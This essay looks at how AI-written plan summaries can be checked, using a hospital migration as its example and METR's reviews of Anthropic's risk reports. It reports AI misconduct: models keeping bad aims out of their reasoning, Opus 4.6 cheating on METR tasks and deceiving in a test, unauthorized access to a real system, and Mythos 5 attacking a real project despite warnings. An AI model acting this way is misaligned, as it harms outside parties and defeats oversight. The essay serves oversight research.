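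If one of the seven turns out to be false, the reviewer should do more than have the planner correct it. One in seven suggests that four or five of the 32 are false, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. The reviewer could then check more claims or put the estimate in its opinion. It can't make the same estimate from an error among the eight important claims, because it didn't choose those at random.

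The reviewer has to choose which claims to check, and the planner shouldn't know in advance which ones they are. If the planner chose the ten claims, it could take them all from the 37 true ones, and the chance of finding an error would fall from 59% to zero.

### The planner still chooses the subject

The main objection to an attestation is that the planner still decides what the summary emphasizes, and the reviewer's signature makes that choice more credible. The planner could devote 31 claims to databases and mention in claim 38 that a slower route would have been safer. If every claim were true and the summary included everything the criteria require, the reviewer would have good reason to sign, but the director might still overlook the safer route.

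An attestation is meant to make readers more confident, so it does harm when that confidence is misplaced. A director who would have been suspicious of an unsigned summary may be less suspicious of a signed one. The planner's summary would then be more likely to be approved, even though the reviewer had added no new facts about the hospital.

ISAE 3000 provides a partial remedy by letting a reviewer add an *emphasis of matter*, a paragraph that draws attention to something fundamental in the document under review. Here it could point the director to claim 38. But it may refer only to information already in the document. If the planner has left out the staged move and the criteria don't require it, the reviewer can't raise it this way.

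A better remedy is a second summary, written by someone who has not seen the planner's. The writer gets the plan and working materials and has one page to tell the director what matters most. For the hospital plan, it might begin: "Everything moves in one weekend. The planner judged a staged move safer but rejected it to save three weeks. Nobody has asked the clinics whether they can manage without records." The director would see immediately how differently the planner had presented the same plan.

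Someone then has to compare the two summaries and list the facts that appear in only one, the figures that disagree, and any large difference in what comes first. This means checking each summary against the other, and each fact in the blind summary is a specific item to look for in the planner's. A difference doesn't prove the planner was wrong, since the blind writer may have misread a step or started with something trivial. The director should get the list, with a reference to the record for each disagreement, rather than a merged summary that hides the disagreements.

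The blind writer should preferably not be the reviewer who signs the attestation, because a reviewer who has written their own account may start defending it. With AI reviewers, two separate sessions are easy to arrange, although sessions of the same model may overlook the same things. If only one person is available, they can write the page during step 2, before opening the planner's summary.

Medical research offers a rough test of whether a second independent account is better than a check of the first. Researchers who combine the results of many trials have to extract data from each report. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* reports that, in an experiment by Buscemi and colleagues on 30 trials, the error rate was 21.7 percentage points lower when two people extracted the data independently than when one extracted it and another verified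 the result. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. The extra errors under verification barely changed the combined estimates of the treatments' effects.

Extracting data from a trial report is more mechanical than summarizing a plan, and both extractors had the same report and the same form to fill in. The experiment supports the idea that a person checking someone else's work catches less than a person starting afresh, but it can't show how large the difference would be for summaries. The verifier also couldn't choose what to question, and giving the reviewer that choice is the main purpose of a blind summary.

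### What the checks cost

Suppose each check takes a person 15 minutes, whether it starts from a claim or a contingency. With 3 false claims and 2 missing contingencies, the hospital group would get the following results for the time it spends.

| Checks | Reviewer's time | Chance of finding a false claim | Chance of finding a missing contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, 4 contingencies | 3.5 hours | 59% | 58% |
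| 25 claims, 9 contingencies | 8.5 hours | 95% | 95% |
| All 40 claims, all 12 contingencies | 13 hours | 100% | 100% |

The times are invented, and the last row assumes a reviewer who never overlooks anything. But the full check takes only 4.5 hours longer than the 95% one, which is a short time given the harm a failed migration could do. Sampling would save far more time on a plan with thousands of claims.

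Reading the 400 steps takes longer than most of the checking, perhaps a day or two for a person. A reviewer who looked up only the steps that the planner cited could skip most of that reading but not make a useful list of expectations. Once someone has read the plan, writing a one-page blind summary might take two more hours, and the comparison another hour. If a different person writes the summary, that person has to read the full plan too.

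An AI reviewer can do the reading and most of the checks much faster, but the cost depends partly on the method. When each consultation had only one note, Fox and colleagues' single-call version cost about a tenth as much per note as the one with separate calls. The separate calls raised fewer false alarms, and their flags named the missing fact, which saves time for whoever follows up. Some checks take human time whichever reviewer the group uses, such as asking a ward manager whether she really agreed to four hours without records.

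The director's time is the hardest to extend, and two summaries, an opinion and a list of differences are too much to read with equal care in one evening. The blind summary and the opinion can each fit on a page, and the list of differences should be short if it leaves out differences in wording. The director could read those first and then turn to the planner's 40 claims, starting with the disputed ones.

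## What outside checks of authors' reports have caught and missed

Reports that companies write about their own AI models are the closest thing to a track record for attestations. Anthropic publishes long arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them using non-public material. A company differs from an AI planner in having competitors, trade secrets, and staff who can spend weeks rewriting a report after a critic has read it. But like the hospital's planner, it knows the work better than the reviewer does, gains from a favourable account and chooses what goes into it.

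### Three favourable verdicts

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of *sabotage*, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same question for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

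| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw beyond the public text | The full report, an internal critique, sample test data, written answers and interviews | The full report, a draft internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions | A draft internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Verdict | The risk is low | The risk is very low but not negligible | The risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish it |
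| Main criticism | A model might hide bad aims without ever writing them in its reasoning trace | The tests could miss misbehaviour, and little evidence showed the limits of the model's abilities | Anthropic relied on a staff survey that showed little, and miscounted it |
| What Anthropic changed | Revised the report and resolved many of the criticisms | Revised the report, which removed two significant criticisms and six minor ones | Prepared changes that METR expected to see in the public version |
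| What stayed out of public view | Small technical passages | Five passages | No marked passages, but much of the underlying evidence |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review, and readers who see only the reviews an author allowed can't tell whether it blocked others. Anthropic reduced the problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the review, that it was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. The hospital group can avoid the problem altogether by having its reviewer report directly to the director.

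Song could count the missed errors after planting 150, but nobody can count the ones METR missed, because nobody knows how dangerous these models really were. METR's reviews are more useful as examples of the faults an outsider can find in an author's report. They also contain at least one gap that neither side knew about.

### A wrong answer on the checklist

Before judging Anthropic's argument in 2025, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions its review would depend on. METR had used a similar *assurance checklist* for its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic completed the list, but METR could publish only the questions. Four of them are simplified below, with versions that would suit the hospital plan.

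| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What the hospital's reviewer could ask the planner to confirm |
|---|---|
| Nobody has seen the model do badly on tests on purpose, and monitoring that should have caught this was running. | No rehearsal lost any records, and someone compared the record counts after every rehearsal. |
| METR can read the model's raw reasoning traces, not summaries. | The reviewer has the original trace of the whole planning session. |
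| The model has no surprising abilities or features that METR hasn't heard about. | The plan needs no tool, account or spare hardware that the reviewer hasn't seen. |
| Anthropic knows nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. | The planner knows of no safer option, objection or failed test that it hasn't handed over. |

The question about tests is the best constructed because the author has to confirm both that it saw no problem and that it would have seen one. If nobody counted the records during rehearsals, a planner's report that none were lost is not evidence that none were.

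Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its models' reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its trace instead of giving them up. The finding therefore strengthened METR's main objection, that the models could have learned to act on bad motives without spelling them out. METR still thought this unlikely in models of such limited ability, and its confidence in the overall conclusion fell only slightly.

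Anthropic reported the problem itself, so the first answer looks more like a failure to check than an attempt to mislead. But the checklist alone would have left the wrong answer in place, as the form did in Rocchia's experiment. The hospital's reviewer should pick the few answers that matter most and ask the planner what each one is based on.

METR also got permission to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it managed only one interview before it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. METR couldn't directly verify some of the numbers it received, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. It conceded at the time that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. The hospital's reviewer is in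 a better position, since the ward managers haven't seen the planner's answers and are easy to reach by phone.

### Right conclusions from weak evidence

Anthropic's main evidence on the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of its own staff. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the model's system card, a technical document Anthropic had already published, and found that five of the 16 had originally answered differently. Three had thought such a replacement was likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

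METR suspected that Anthropic's follow-up had put pressure on the employees it contacted, but didn't know enough about the process to tell. If Anthropic went back only to the people who had said yes, the number of yes answers could fall but not rise. Even zero yes answers out of 16 would prove little, because if one in six of all employees thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

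Problems with a staff survey came up again in May. According to METR, Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarized the results. METR also criticized the survey's size, framing and coarse questions. The hospital's planner could make the same mistake by writing that no ward objected to the outage when one ward manager never replied. A reviewer who asked for the original replies would find the mistake in minutes.

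In the May review, METR judged Anthropic's conclusion separately from the evidence Anthropic gave for it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. A verdict of "agree" alone would have hidden the failure of Anthropic's argument. The hospital's reviewer should likewise tell the director whether a claim is true and, separately, whether the planner gave good grounds for it. The second answer is a better guide to the claims that the reviewer had no time to check.

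METR could also consider how the model had behaved since its release. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The director can't do this with a migration that happens once. If the planner's evidence on the length of the outage is inadequate, only another rehearsal before the weekend will make up for it.

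### Criticisms that disappear between drafts

An early version of the October 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues in the meantime, so anyone who reads only the corrected report and the final review will overestimate the quality of the author's first draft.

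For Opus 4.6, METR therefore recommended that people read its review of the version Anthropic originally submitted. The same advice suits the hospital group. The planner's corrected summary is the best one for tonight's decision, but its first draft is better evidence of what its next summary will be like if no one reviews it.

METR withdrew some criticisms for reasons that readers can't examine. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused fewer tasks related to safety research than earlier models did, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic's private explanation satisfied METR, which withdrew the criticism but wasn't free to repeat the explanation. METR marked each such case as "resolved by private correspondence", so readers at least know where they are relying on its word. The hospital's reviewer has no need for private resolutions, because any answer from the planner that settles a point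 can go into the summary.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower on it than reported. A lower score would mean the model was worse at carrying out hidden tasks, so METR became slightly less worried about that ability. But it also became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments. A reviewer who learns of an error should trust the author's unchecked claims less, even if the error worked against the author.

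### An incident missing from the record

In March, METR listed the main examples it knew of in which Opus 4.6 had clearly misbehaved, including deception in a simulated business test and cheating on METR's own tasks. METR had found the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though it hadn't tested the two under identical conditions. Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the listed behaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find.

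At least one other event would have interested METR. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew this in March. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how it was discovered. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving its models. The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts to give METR.

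The model had been told during the test that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, so the incident may reflect a badly configured test more than the model's aims. METR might have reached the same verdict if it had known about the incident. The incident also happened before the model's release, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about weeks of public use without trouble. But it does show that "no known incidents" is weak evidence until someone has searched properly. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers.

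The discovery also supports outside review, although the reviewer hadn't yet read the transcripts. Preparing to hand over the files made the author notice that some were missing. The hospital's planner might find its own gap in the same way if it had to produce the message in which each ward accepted the outage.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method is sensitive, because a search that misses one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The four incidents also resembled one another, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. An incident of another kind could be harder to find.

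Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate the incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the terms that Anthropic announced on 9 September. METR gets broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. It published two other reports about Anthropic on 5 November, but the research behind them is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

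### Two accounts of one attack

The author and an outsider have each published an account of another incident. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes what AISI and Anthropic each published about it on 23 October.

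AISI focused on how Mythos 5 responded to warnings. The model continued after learning that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, and it often acknowledged that it might cause harm. In its reasoning, it often treated real targets as simulated. AISI added that other models had made unauthorized attacks in simulated tests, so the problem might not be limited to Mythos 5.

Anthropic pointed out that the attack had failed and that the safeguards it uses in its general-release models had been switched off. It also measured how often models began the attack when the session was restarted from one point in the transcript, which AISI's account, as Kumari tells it, does not include. Over many replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time.

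Anthropic supplied the comparison that makes Mythos 5 look worst, though it also included two mitigating facts, while AISI supplied the context that makes the model look less unusual. Based on stakes alone, one would expect the company to play down its model's faults and the outsider to stress them. But Anthropic had the means to rerun its own model from the middle of a session, and what it learned that way included the most damaging number in either account.

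This doesn't prove that authors can be trusted to report facts that reflect badly on them. Anthropic knew that AISI was involved and had reported the incident, so it had less to gain from silence. AISI had run the test, so it had an interest in how people judged the test's design. A short news article also includes only a few points from each account, so the originals may have more in common than it suggests. Still, the comparison supports asking for two separately written accounts of the hospital plan. A director who read only one account of the incident would have learned either how often the model attacked or how it reacted to warnings, and would want to know both before giving it access to a hospital network.

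### From criticizing a case to building one

A reviewer who starts with the author's argument can test each step but may never ask whether it was the right argument to make. METR acknowledged this limit when it published its 2025 review, saying that outsiders should also carry out their own assessments, which might consider different dangers and approach them differently.

Reviewers can still find some omissions without starting from scratch. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report listed the assumptions its conclusion depended on. One was that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale in ways that gave the model more opportunity for sabotage. The report on Opus 4.6 lacked that assumption, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. Comparing an author's latest report with its previous one takes little effort. If the planner's summary of an earlier migration had a section on how the wards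 would cope, its absence from the new summary would be easy to notice.

Reviewers need to know the subject to notice other omissions. In May, METR objected that Anthropic had focused on the full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially long before then. In the autumn, METR estimated that speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For about 11 weeks, it had access to internal data and could interview staff.

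METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer data, from models Anthropic had not released, and not because METR read the same data more suspiciously. METR gave very little weight to informal staff polls, in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Employees had put little effort into these guesses, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

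METR still had doubts after building its own case. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed to some extent. The work also took far longer than a hospital's reviewer could spend on one plan. A reviewer with one day could build an independent case for only one or two claims, such as the length of the outage, and would have to rely on critiquing the planner's case for the rest.

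### Just under a factor of two

The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary, also compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

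A reviewer who checked the public sentence against the evidence would have had to pass it, because 1.97 is less than 2. The sentence misleads by leaving out how close the figure was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about it. If the wards can manage for four hours and the planner expects an outage of three hours and 55 minutes, it could mislead the director in the same way by truthfully saying that it expects an outage of "under four hours". The criteria for the summary should therefore require a range for any figure that is close to a limit.

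METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Claude may well spot errors there, but its review can't replace an outsider's, because Anthropic trained it and it belongs to the family of models under assessment. METR also reviewed that section, with much less access than it had for the research section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk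 Report* as relatively lightweight. An approver who saw METR's name on both reviews might give them equal weight, so reviewers have good reason to state at the top how much access they had.

### Redactions and missing evidence

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to publicly assess its redactions as well as its argument. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, and found the reasons fair on balance. METR's conclusions depended on some of the missing material, about how far Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, so it got Anthropic to describe that material. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic attributed four of its five cuts to intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

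The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because evidence that was never included in a report doesn't show up as a redaction. The report that METR reviewed in May had no marked redactions for it to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. The hospital's reviewer should ask which claims in the summary have no source the director can open, as well as whether someone has blanked out part of a document.

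By November the cuts were much heavier. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about the pace of research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. According to Infobae, METR thinks this leaves the public relying on its judgement more than is ideal.

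Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but a reader who doubts METR's estimate still can't examine most of the evidence behind it.

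## Testing whether the approver is better informed

An accurate summary can still fail. The operations director might read that the planner rated a staged move safer, not take it in, and approve the single-weekend move anyway. The summary is useful only if it helps the director send back bad plans and approve good ones. Both matter, because a director could avoid approving any bad plans by rejecting everything. Checking the summary against the record can't show how people will decide after reading it, so someone has to test it on readers.

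### Clearer displays, more confident readers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In them, an agent browsed the web to answer questions or place orders.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a step-by-step account with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

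The second study tried three shorter accounts of finished work.

| Design | What it showed | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

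Each design had its own three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A hospital summary that describes a sensible sequence of database copies could reassure the director in the same way, even if nobody has asked the clinics.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the agent's full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary display to 77% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements. The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from accepting two more right answers. With the new display, they recognized wrong answers faster,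 in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

With only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could have missed a real improvement, and the size of the change in confidence is very uncertain. The extra confidence plausibly arose because the researchers wrote the specification by hand but followed the agent's own account. A requirement got a green tick whenever the agent had wrongly recorded it as met, so participants were in effect reading the agent's summary in a better layout.

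### Approving a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied a decision closer to the director's. Its 248 participants saw an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, such as changing currency or setting an alarm, and said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws.

They trusted the good plans 75 to 97% of the time, depending on the task and the group, but distrusted the flawed ones only 3 to 27% of the time. Overall they were right about half the time, the same as someone who trusted every plan.

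That scoring is somewhat harsh, because the agent could sometimes make up for a flaw. With no help from users, it carried out a flawed plan for paying a credit card correctly 78% of the time. Another plan put two currency transactions into a single step, and the agent never completed the task unless a user edited the plan. At most a fifth of participants in the groups that couldn't edit this plan distrusted it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, but the finding concerns what people noticed in short plans, and flaws in a 400-step plan would hardly be easier to notice.

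About half of the participants could edit the plans. On average, their edits slightly improved the currency plan but made all three good plans worse. So if the director changes the hospital plan before approving it, someone should check the changes too.

Asking approvers a question before they decide may help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed short AI plans for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step before giving their final judgement. Others had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and a third group did both.

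The question about assumptions reduced unwarranted acceptance the most, and it didn't increase mental effort. Combining the questions did not appear to help more. Yet participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so the hospital group shouldn't choose an arrangement by asking approvers which one they like. For the outage, the director could ask what the plan assumes about the wards.

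None of these studies varied who wrote the summary. No 2026 study appears to compare how well people judge a plan from its author's summary with how well they judge it from an independently written one. In Chu's experiment, the readers were AI agents, and each plan's author wrote its summary. The hospital group would have to run the comparison itself.

### A trial with the hospital plan

The trial needs sound plans, defective plans and people who do jobs like the director's.

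1. Engineers and ward managers correct the plan until they can find nothing wrong with it. This is the sound version.
2. The group produces variants with one known defect each. In one, the old system might shut down before a second copy of every record exists. In another, nobody at the clinics has agreed to the outage.
3. Each of the four arrangements produces its summary of every version, with an attestation where the arrangement includes one.
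4. Approvers read the result and either approve the plan or send it back with a reason. The group records their decision and reading time.
5. Approvers then answer questions about what the plan will do.

The defects should arise in the planner's own session. If someone swaps two steps after the planner has finished, the planner may summarize the original order, which is still in its context. It is better to change the planner's inputs, for instance by giving it a rehearsal log with the wrong copying speed, and use the resulting plan.

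The group can plant omissions the same way. It could set up a session in which the planner rejects a safer route, or in which a ward manager agrees to the outage and later changes her mind. Chu traced 18 invented permissions to withdrawn approvals, and only 5 of the summaries mentioned the withdrawal.

Before the trial, an engineer should confirm that each defect can be found and is absent from the sound version, much as Smyth and colleagues did for the defects in OverclaimBench. Each approver should use every arrangement, but with a different defect each time, since someone who has found a defect once will look for it again. A rejection counts as a detection only if the approver's reason identifies the planted defect.

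A typical question for step 5 is "What will the system do if the link fails at step 210?" The correct answer might be that it retries for 20 minutes and then goes back to the old data centre. This resembles the counterfactual prediction tests on AI models, except that the approver makes the prediction. Approvers should rate their confidence and be able to answer "the summary doesn't say." A confident wrong answer is worse than admitting the gap, because a director who knows about a gap can ask about it. The questions come after the decision because, as in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, asking them beforehand could change how people judge the plan.

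The group should also record whether each summary mentioned the defect. If a summary left it out, the writer or the reviewer needs to do better. If the approver missed a defect that the summary mentioned, the summary's layout or length may be the problem.

Suppose the trial gives these invented results for two of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Defective plans sent back | Sound plans sent back | Reading time |
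|---|---|---|---|
| Author alone | 60% | 10% | 60 minutes |
| Author with attestation | 80% | 25% | 90 minutes |

If 10 of every 100 plans are defective, approvers who have only the author's summary approve 4 defective plans and delay 9 sound ones. With the attestation, they approve 2 defective plans and delay 22 or 23 sound ones. Ignoring reading time, the attestation is worth having if approving a defective plan does at least seven times as much harm as delaying a sound one, which is almost certainly true for a hospital migration.

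### How many defects to plant

If approvers miss a share *m* of defects, the probability that they catch all of *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If approvers catch all of 20 defects, *m* is 0.139, so their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. To bring the limit below 5%, they would have to catch all of 59 defects, or 92 of 93. The same formula applies to false alarms, so approvers would have to pass all of 59 sound plans to show that their false alarm rate is below 5%.

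Comparing arrangements takes more readings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, the group needs about 80 readings of defective plans for each arrangement, or 320 for all four, plus readings of sound plans. No hospital group could justify this for one weekend's work, but the planner's supplier or several hospital groups together could. A small trial can still expose a bad arrangement. If approvers miss 6 of the first 20 defects, the group can conclude that something is wrong without testing another 39.

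The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the planted defects are representative of real ones. If all 59 defects are steps in the wrong order, the result is weak evidence about omissions. If one person does all the reading, the result may apply only to that person.

### How real defects may differ

People can plant only the defects they think of. A team that had forgotten about the clinics would not have planted a missing clinic agreement, and its trial would have given the summary a good score. To find less obvious defects, the group could draw on past incidents, such as TSB's two data centres that were supposed to match, or the Southern Trust engineer who changed the settings on the live centre.

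The most serious defects may also be the hardest to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of 23 kinds of agent failure. The more serious a kind of failure seemed, the less noticeable users expected it to be (rank correlation −0.61). Failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control and taking a consequential action without asking. The users were judging written scenarios, and nobody measured whether they would have caught the failures. Their ratings are still a reason to report detection rates for serious and minor defects separately.

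*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that human reviewers of research miss most planted errors and improve little with training.

Participants in a trial may also check more carefully than they would at work because they expect to find something wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on how such expectations affect checking, apparently with AI models as reviewers. 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewers knew this, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Whenever they looked up a line that exposed the error, they corrected it, so they were able to fix errors but often didn't check for them. An attestation that makes a director less suspicious could likewise lead the director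 to check less and miss errors.

The paper also warns that planted defects can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones. The plan was to check this against errors the drafting model made by itself, but the model made none in 140 briefs.

A more realistic trial would hide a few defective plans among ordinary approvals, with the approvers' general consent and a guarantee that no defective plan runs. It would be very slow, because if one plan in 20 were defective, approvers would have to read 1,180 plans to see 59 defective ones.

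### Warning signs in use

Once an arrangement is in use, the simplest warning sign is a reviewer who never disagrees. If one summary in ten deserved a qualified opinion and the reviewer always noticed, 30 clean opinions in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. Such a run could mean that the planner is unusually good or that the reviewer is missing problems, so the group should plant an error in the next summary to see whether the reviewer catches it. Agreement among several similar AI reviewers adds little evidence, since a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

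*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the amount of code passing a human approval step doesn't show how deeply anyone reviewed it, which defects escaped or whether the step changed a decision. The group should therefore also record how often the director sends a plan back, asks for a change or overrules the reviewer.

Another sign is that summaries are the same length regardless of risk. If the summaries for moving a test database and for moving every patient record both contain 40 claims, the planner is probably filling in a template. If the group has set a page limit, it can instead check how much of each summary covers irreversible steps and outages.

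The most informative sign is a problem that comes as a surprise during the move even though the planner had recorded it in the working materials. Suppose one hospital's copy runs three hours late because its laboratory was sending results, and the planner had noted this pattern during a rehearsal. If the summary left it out, the summary failed. If the summary included it and the director didn't act on it, the problem is how the director reads. If nobody had foreseen it, the planning was at fault, and a better summary would not have helped. A thousand-page trace will mention almost everything somewhere, so the group should count only what the planner had marked as likely or serious.

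Before blaming the summary, the group should check the execution log to see whether the system followed the plan. Mittal and colleagues identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts, and 11.5% of them were departures from the expected course, such as an approved plan.

Staff should write surprises down as they happen. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read an example of it said they had experienced it. A director who asks a month later whether anything unexpected happened may be told no, even by staff who spent that Sunday waiting for the laboratory's records.
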